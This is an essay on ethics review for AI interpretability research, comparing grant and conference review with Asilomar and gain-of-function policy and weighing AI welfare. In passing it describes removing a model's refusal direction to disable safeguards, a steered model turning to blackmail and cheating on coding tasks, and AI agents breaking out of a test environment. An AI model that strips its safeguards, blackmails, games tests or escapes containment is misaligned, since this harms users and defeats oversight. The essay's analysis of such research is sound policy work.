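A real proposal to build an algorithm that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic raised a similar problem. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that someone could use the algorithm to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation that this case led the review to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

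### What Stanford's figures show

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six of the large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project. By November 2024 it had reviewed over 160 proposals, together worth over $67 million, from more than 250 researchers. It had raised bias as a risk in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and loss of privacy in 45%.

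Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 small projects, and 23 replied. All 23 were willing to go through the review again, and 58% felt that it had influenced their project's design. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%. Some applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually sympathetic to it. The survey is good evidence that researchers will tolerate the review, but it didn't measure whether their projects did less harm.

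The review has lasted, which is some evidence that it is practical. Applicants for Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* still had to submit a one-page statement, and the panel's recommendation was one of the selection criteria for about 25 grants of up to $75,000.

Ethics review before a project starts works well when the project's uses are foreseeable, because the team can still change its plans. Interpretability research is harder to review in advance because researchers often don't know what they will find. A team studying grammar might come across the mechanism behind a model's refusals. Bernstein and colleagues planned to check projects again through annual grant reports, but a seed grant lasts only a year, so the team may already have published by then. Requiring teams to return to the panel after an unexpected dual-use finding would work better.

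Researchers who don't need the money can also avoid the review. For example, Franco, Rohr and colleagues ran some of their experiments for *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) on a Mac. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could tie a similar review to jobs or internships. AI companies might do better to tie it to computing time, which large interpretability experiments require.

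### What authors write for conferences

Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fill in a checklist of sixteen questions. These include whether the paper discusses harm to society, whether there are safeguards for releasing risky data or models, and whether an ethics board approved any research on people. The checklist covers researchers whom a grant programme's rules would not cover.

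Franco and colleagues developed a way to trace which parts of a model cause it to attend to particular words. Their checklist refers to a one-sentence discussion of risks, in which they warn that people could use interpretability findings to "identify and modify circuits involved in model safeguards". They marked the checklist's question about safeguards as not applicable, saying that a paper about interpretability poses no such risks.

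The second answer is defensible because the question concerns high-risk data and models, whereas the researchers were releasing code. But the checklist never required them to explain what they had done about the risk they named. Its guidelines say only that authors "could" discuss ways to reduce a harm.

*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists five possible harms in a single sentence, including malicious manipulation and the exposure of private training data. A few pages later, it marks the safeguards question as not applicable, with the explanation that "the paper poses no such risks".

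Ethics statements written without this checklist can be just as superficial. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, present free software that makes interpretability experiments easier to run. It lets users remove a chosen direction from a model's activations, which is how people use the refusal finding to disable safeguards. The researchers acknowledge in a three-sentence ethics statement that people could misuse the software to weaken safeguards. They ask users to follow their institutions' policies, the models' licences and responsible disclosure practices, but the people most likely to misuse the software are the least likely to comply.

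None of these authors hid anything, and most of their work probably carries little risk. The forms are weak because authors get credit for mentioning a harm but have to say almost nothing about what they did to prevent it.

Conferences can also have ordinary reviewers, senior editors, or a separate committee review the ethics of a paper, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). Ordinary reviewers may lack the expertise or time, so a committee is the better choice, and it can make acceptance conditional on changes. But the committee sees only the papers that reviewers flag, and reviewers have little reason to flag a paper marked "not applicable" on ethics.

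| | Research ethics board | Stanford's review | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People in the study | Society | Both, mostly through the authors' own answers |
| Timing | Before researchers collect data | Before they receive the grant | After they have written the paper |
| Strongest sanction | Stopping the study | Recommending against funding | Refusing the paper |

Rejecting a paper does little to contain a finding that its authors have already posted online. The checklist would be more useful if authors had to state on it whether their method or code makes a safeguard easier to remove and, if so, which developers they had told. They would then have a reason to warn developers before submitting, when a warning could still help.

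### Could an experiment harm the model?

All these reviews are about harm to people. Some philosophers think that advanced AI systems might also have interests, in which case an experiment could wrong the system. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (Butlin and Lappas, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The case for concern begins with sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If a being can suffer, suffering is against its interests, and most philosophers who work on the question accept that this gives others a reason to spare it from suffering. Such a being is a moral patient, which means it matters for its own sake, whereas a wheelchair matters only because of the person who uses it.

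Whether a computer could be sentient depends largely on whether computational functionalism is true, the theory that carrying out the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. In 2023, Butlin, Long and others drew up fourteen signs of consciousness from theories in neuroscience. They found no AI system with more than a few of these signs, but thought that engineers could build most of the signs into systems with existing techniques. The philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious successors to language models within a decade at 25% or more, but warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously.

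Others reject the theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness requires life, because the brain's predictions about the body and the world are tied to keeping cells alive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks that large-scale electrical patterns in the brain may explain some of what experience is like, and that conventional computer chips can't reproduce them. If either is right, a language model could imitate distress perfectly without feeling anything.

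No known experiment would settle whether a model has feelings, since a model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any. In January 2025 Butlin and Lappas saw little reason to think that any existing system was conscious. Chalmers listed recurrent processing, in which information loops back through the system, among the features that standard language models are said to lack, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now uses recurrent depth. It is an open question whether this kind of recurrence matters for consciousness, but researchers can't assume that a judgement about the models of 2023 holds for those of 2026.

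### Five principles and a model steered towards desperation

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium on research into AI consciousness, because such research could help people create systems that suffer. Butlin and Lappas disagree, pointing out that companies might build a conscious system by accident while pursuing better performance, so stopping the research wouldn't guarantee a good outcome. They instead propose five voluntary principles, which they want the leading AI developers to adopt, even those that don't study consciousness.

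An experiment in Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) is a good test of these principles. The researchers looked for directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. Steering the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario and to cheat on programming tasks. Steering it towards "calm" made both less likely. The researchers didn't claim that the model felt anything.

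| Principle | What it asks of an organisation | How the experiment compares |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Give priority to research that helps prevent suffering in AI systems or explains the risks and benefits of AI consciousness | Partly fits: the work was about behaviour, but could help researchers look for signs of distress |
| Development | Develop conscious systems only to serve those objectives, and minimise the risk of suffering | The model already existed, so only the second half is relevant |
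| Phased approach | Progress gradually, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts | Would favour starting with a simpler model and consulting an outsider before using a frontier one |
| Knowledge sharing | Publish, but keep back what would help irresponsible people create conscious systems | Fits: the paper explains a model and gives no recipe for a conscious one |
| Communication | Avoid overconfident claims in either direction | Fits |

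The principles are mainly about building systems, so they give little guidance on what researchers may do to a model that already exists. Butlin and Lappas suggest borrowing from the ethics of animal research, which aims to replace animals where possible, reduce their number, and refine procedures so that they do less harm. For the emotion experiment, replacement would mean using a smaller model wherever it could answer the question. Reduction would mean fewer runs that steer the model towards "desperate", and refinement would mean using the weakest steering that still shows an effect.

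Reduction, which here means intervening on a model fewer times, conflicts with getting good evidence. Supporting a claim about steering requires random directions as controls and enough runs to rule out chance, all of which add interventions. In animal research, scientists calculate the smallest sample that can answer the question and use no more. The same calculation would suit models and would also save computing time.

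It's also unclear what the experiment did to the model. Any system that can write a convincing novel needs some representation of desperation, and steering the model along that representation may only make it write like a desperate character. Asking the model for consent doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because its answer depends on how its developer trained it. Butlin and Lappas object to training chatbots to insist that they can't be conscious. Such training would mislead the public and make a model's own statements useless as evidence.

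On present evidence, the experiment was justified. It showed something about when a model resorts to blackmail, which matters to people whatever the model feels, and the chance that it caused suffering seems low. But the precautions require so little effort that even a low chance of suffering is reason enough to take them.

### When safety research and AI welfare conflict

In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims observe that many AI safety measures, including constraint, deception, surveillance and alteration, would raise serious ethical questions if used on humans or animals. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and protecting the systems themselves. They want researchers to reduce this tension where possible and handle what remains responsibly.

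Several experiments in earlier sections fit this description. Anthropic's 100 invented scenarios worked only if Sonnet 4.5 treated them as real. Probes read information that a model hasn't expressed in its output, and steering changes a model's internal state without its agreement. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the model responsible.

One reply is that there is no tension if models have no interests. Butlin and Lappas take seriously the possibility that they do, but warn that protecting systems that aren't moral patients could divert resources from people and delay useful technology. Their warning is a strong argument against halting safety tests for a model's sake, but it gives little reason to reject precautions that take almost no money or effort.

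A second reply is that training a model may be closer to raising a child than to brainwashing a person, because brainwashing alters someone who already exists, whereas training also brings the model into being. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it is permissible to create AI systems that willingly serve people, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza disagree. The comparison with raising a child fits ordinary training better than steering, which researchers usually apply to a finished model.

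The aims of AI safety and model welfare also overlap. Interpretability is one of the few ways to look for signs of distress that a model doesn't report, and a model that reliably behaves well needs less surveillance and constraint. Where the aims conflict, safety should usually come first for now, because the danger to people from an unsafe model is much better established than the model's capacity to suffer. A developer that skipped a deception test to avoid deceiving the model would expose other people to a known risk to prevent a harm that may not exist.

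Anthropic has done the most in practice. It announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Preserving weights is one of the few measures that both keep evidence for investigators and avoid destroying something that might turn out to matter morally.

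However, these measures concern how the company deploys and retires its models. None of them requires a researcher to explain, before steering a model towards desperation, why the experiment needs that model, that steering strength and that many runs. A company could ask for these explanations on the form its researchers use to request computing time.

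## Rules made before the risks were known: recombinant DNA and virus research

A review form that asks about risks is of little use when nobody knows what they are. Biologists have faced this problem twice, first in the early 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species, and again in 2011, when two teams altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between mammals. Some scientists thought the work was urgent, others feared it could start an epidemic, and nobody had the data to settle the argument.

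### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers assemble from different organisms. They often copy it by putting it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar déjà vu?* (Stevens and Newman, 2025) describes how the young researcher Robert Pollack phoned the Stanford biologist Paul Berg in 1971 and urged him not to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*.

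Three years later, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that they didn't already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

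Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. It probably helped that the pause was narrow and that a meeting was due to reconsider it within months.

### Asilomar and the four levels of containment

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concedes that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first". It sets out four levels:

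| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally swap genes | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria | Gloves, rooms that keep air from flowing out, weakened bacteria |
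| High | Adding genes that could make a bacterium severely harmful | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, weakened bacteria that researchers have rigorously tested |

Biologists had realised that they could breed weakened strains of bacteria that barely survive outside a laboratory, so an escape would matter much less. They expected these strains to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude and agreed to share them freely. The statement still told researchers to test a weakened strain before relying on it.

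The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being. These used DNA from highly dangerous microbes, toxin genes, or batches of more than ten litres that could make harmful products.

They also planned for the possibility that their risk ratings were wrong. In the statement, they called the ratings interim, expected them to move up or down, and suggested yearly workshops to reconsider them. They also listed unknowns, such as how well laboratory bacteria survive in the wild, and asked for research to resolve them.

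The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and three grades of weakened bacteria. Evidence soon suggested that the risks were lower than first feared. In 1977, scientists who reviewed the evidence concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH began to relax the rules the next year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

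Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments in the 33 years since Asilomar without a reported incident. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this as proof that careful controls let risky science proceed safely. But the record would look much the same if the danger had been small all along, and the evidence that led NIH to relax the rules suggests it was. The history does show that rules can start strict and loosen as evidence comes in, without stopping the science.

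The scope of the rules was much slower to change. They covered the technique that had alarmed people in 1974, so they did not apply to disease-causing microbes that nobody had modified. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, which would cover natural microbes that cause human disease, according to the summary of changes from NIH (2026). A rule for interpretability could have the same fault if it named a tool, such as feature dictionaries, that researchers might abandon within a few years.

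### Who set the agenda

The scientists at Asilomar wrote rules for their own work, and critics have objected ever since. The Ford School's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025) summarises an editorial by Shobita Parthasarathy, who suggests that the conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of the public around the world. In a *Science* article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Hurlbut argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually made people distrust them.

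Critics also complain that Asilomar delayed useful research over a danger that never appeared. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that the historian Luis Campos has found three competing accounts of the conference, which describe it as a model of responsibility, a needless disruption or an elitist exclusion of the public. Calling it needless relies on hindsight, since nobody in 1974 could have known that the bacteria were so harmless. The other two accounts are compatible, because a small group of experts can write sensible safety rules and still have no right to decide alone what the technology is for.

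Stevens and Newman, whose article appeared on a website that campaigns against genetic modification, quote the historian Charles Weiner's finding that the organisers kept ethical issues and possible abuses of the research off the agenda. This probably made agreement easier, but it left a practical gap, because airlocks and weakened bacteria protect people from accidents but not from someone who learns the technique and wants to cause an epidemic.

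A similarly narrow group wrote the rules for interpretability. Companies, evaluators and researchers wrote most of the standards and contracts for outside access, and few of the people an unsafe model would affect helped write them.

### The bird flu papers

Deliberate misuse became the main issue in 2011. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about half of those known to have caught it have died. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

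In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. But nobody had a workable way to get those details to the scientists and health officials who needed them, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured full publication. The board considered revised papers in March and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers were published by June.

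*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the dispute as a precedent for restricting the spread of dangerous findings. It is a weak precedent, because the restriction lasted only a few months and the journals then published the methods. The dispute is better evidence that publication is a bad time to start a review. By December 2011 the viruses existed, the teams knew how to make them, and many other people had heard the main result, so the board could decide only about the text.

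### Moving the review to before the funding

US policy gradually moved the decision earlier. In 2012 the government told its agencies to look for dual-use risks in the biology they funded, and in 2014 it gave universities and other institutions duties of their own. That October, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and smallpox, the government paused funding for experiments that might make flu or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or easier to spread. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects before funding them. However, its reviewers saw only the handful of projects that the funding agency referred to them.

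A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means making a microbe or toxin more harmful or easier to spread in ways that could seriously harm society. The order gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, but they took more than 14 months.

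The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that seeks any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing them, if the consequences could be serious. The outcomes include helping a microbe to infect new species, resist treatment or weaken the protection a vaccine gives. Research that only might produce such an outcome has to go through a review:

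1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project might qualify.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution weigh the risks against the benefits before applying for money. The committee has at least five members, none with a conflict of interest.
3. If the agency is considering the project, the two write a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work within the limits.
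4. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, and the funding agency decides.

The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers denied that their projects might qualify. This should help with the longstanding problem of agencies referring too few projects. If an experiment unexpectedly produces something in the banned category, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

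The policy calls the review body independent. It will be independent of the researchers, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials can sit on it. This protects adequately against a scientist who underrates the danger of a favourite project, but less well against a government that wants a particular answer.

Critics mostly object to the wording. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, told a magazine in an article republished by Huxiu that the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. Earlier policies relied on lists of microbes, while this one asks researchers to judge the risk themselves. A list misses new dangers, but researchers can tell whether a microbe is on it. About half of the 40 projects suspended since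 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that a ban is itself risky. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

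### How long a temporary pause lasts

These histories include four pauses, and only the first ended roughly when its organisers had planned.

| Pause | What would end it | Planned length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | An international meeting | Until early 1975 | Seven months for most experiments |
| Flu researchers' own pause, 2012 | Time to discuss the risks | 60 days | A year |
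| US funding pause, 2014 | A new review policy | No fixed date | Over three years |
| US funding pause, 2025 | A new policy, guidance and a review body | 120 days for the policy | At least 16 months |

The July 2026 policy left the latest pause in place. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. The body was due within 90 days. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage and 180 in another.

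The people who called the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research had reason to end it, because they wanted to get back to work and had a meeting to prepare for. In the 2025 pause on virus research, officials controlled how long researchers had to wait. A pause on AI research would need to expire on a set date unless someone renewed it and gave reasons. Otherwise, its length would depend on how quickly a government office works.

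Scheduled revision has a similar weakness. The 2026 policy requires a review at least every four years, which is better than having no schedule, but four years is a long time even in biology. In AI, a rule written four years ago would predate most of the methods and all of the models that assessors now handle.

At Asilomar, biologists agreed to give up a short list of experiments for a time in exchange for permission to continue nearly everything else, and nobody asked them to abandon the main aim of their field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research, and proposes prohibiting work that makes AI more capable. Asilomar supports the more modest conclusion that scientists may accept narrow, temporary bans when most of their work can continue.

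### The argument from urgency

Biologists could wait seven months because bacteria weren't becoming more dangerous in the meantime. AI companies keep building stronger models whether or not anyone can explain how they work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei argued that interpretability is in a race with the intelligence of the models. He would bet on it becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, like an MRI scan, within five to ten years. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts are right, the powerful models would arrive three to nine years before the diagnostic method, and anything that slowed interpretability research would lengthen the gap.

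Amodei wanted more researchers and more money for the field. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred making them disclose how they test models, including how they use interpretability. He also supported export controls on chips, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, part of which they could use to make interpretability work.

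As the head of Anthropic, Amodei has an interest in light rules, and he wrote openly that the company hoped to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. His argument is still a good one against an Asilomar-style pause on interpretability research, but it doesn't apply to rules that slow the development of more powerful models. If a company had to examine a model properly before releasing it, interpretability researchers would gain time. His case for export controls depends on the same reasoning.

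The main reply is that people in a hurry adopt bad practices and then can't get rid of them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that each was partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Anyone who had relied on either study in the meantime would have had no warning. Small choices can cause such conflicts. For example, researchers often test a component by copying its activations from one run of the model into another, and how they score the result can change which components look important.

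The field has no widely enforced standards that would catch this, and researchers have little reason to check for it themselves. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that most new machine-learning methods must beat established benchmarks, while interpretability has no such clear signal of success and gives little credit for showing that a method is useful in practice. Interpretability could repeat the experience of psychology, where, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts, researchers reformed their methods only after questionable practices had filled the literature with false positives. If companies and regulators build procedures around a weak method now, they will also have to undo those procedures later.

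Lan and colleagues also oppose a rigid rulebook and think the field benefited from starting without one. Their proposal is close in spirit to Asilomar's interim ratings. Researchers would use an online platform to post replications, failed experiments and criticisms, and to draw up minimal guidelines that anyone could challenge with evidence. They warn against trusting the resulting audits before testing them in practice, and against treating a completed checklist as proof that a study is sound.

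Many of these checks are quick, so urgency is a weak reason to skip most of them. For example, running a method on an untrained network as well as a trained one adds little time to a project that takes months. Amodei's point is a stronger argument against slow requirements, such as having an outside group replicate every finding before a company may act on it.

### Where the comparison fails

Interpretability research is meant to reduce hazards, and it usually studies ones that already exist. In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, Hobbhahn contrasts two kinds of virus research. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study defences is certain to create a new threat and may never lead to a vaccine, whereas developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses creates no new threat. Reading the activations of a model that a company already sells is much more like the vaccine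 work, so pausing it would do very little to protect people.

An exemption should depend on whether an experiment creates something more dangerous than what existed before. Good intentions alone don't justify one, since Fouchier and Kawaoka also wanted to prevent a pandemic. Some experiments on models do create something more dangerous, for example by training a capable model to sabotage its users' work.

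Tiered containment suits those experiments fairly well. Planting a fault in a small model that can't do much harm is like using weakened bacteria. A researcher who needed a frontier model would have to work on isolated machines and test the isolation first, as the Asilomar statement required for weakened strains. The test matters because isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

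A second difference is that a few companies hold the most capable models, which makes AI more like the biology of 1975 than that of today. In *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (Michigan Public, 2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale says that control was easier then because so few people did the work, whereas many now have access to the tools. The AI companies could in principle agree on a rule as quickly as Berg's colleagues did, but they are commercial rivals, and each would have to trust the others to follow it.

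The usual American means of enforcement would also miss frontier AI companies. NIH's guidelines and the 2026 policy are both enforced through conditions on federal research money, which these companies don't depend on. According to the policy itself, stopping privately funded work would take further legislation. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests controlling access to computing power instead, because powerful AI systems need so much of it. That could cover experiments on the largest models, but not someone steering a small open model on a laptop.

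Finally, nobody can contain a digital finding the way a laboratory can contain a sample. Every precaution in the Asilomar table is designed for a physical danger in a room. The direction that controls a model's refusals is a list of a few thousand numbers that anyone can copy, so nobody can take it back once it is released. The bird flu papers are a closer parallel because their danger also lay in information, and the attempt to withhold it failed. The 2026 policy does little to control such information at the source. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved.

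A leaked finding is less dangerous than an escaped virus in one respect, because a virus can spread on its own while a finding does no harm until somebody uses it. If the finding reveals a weakness in a closed model, the developer may be able to fix it first.
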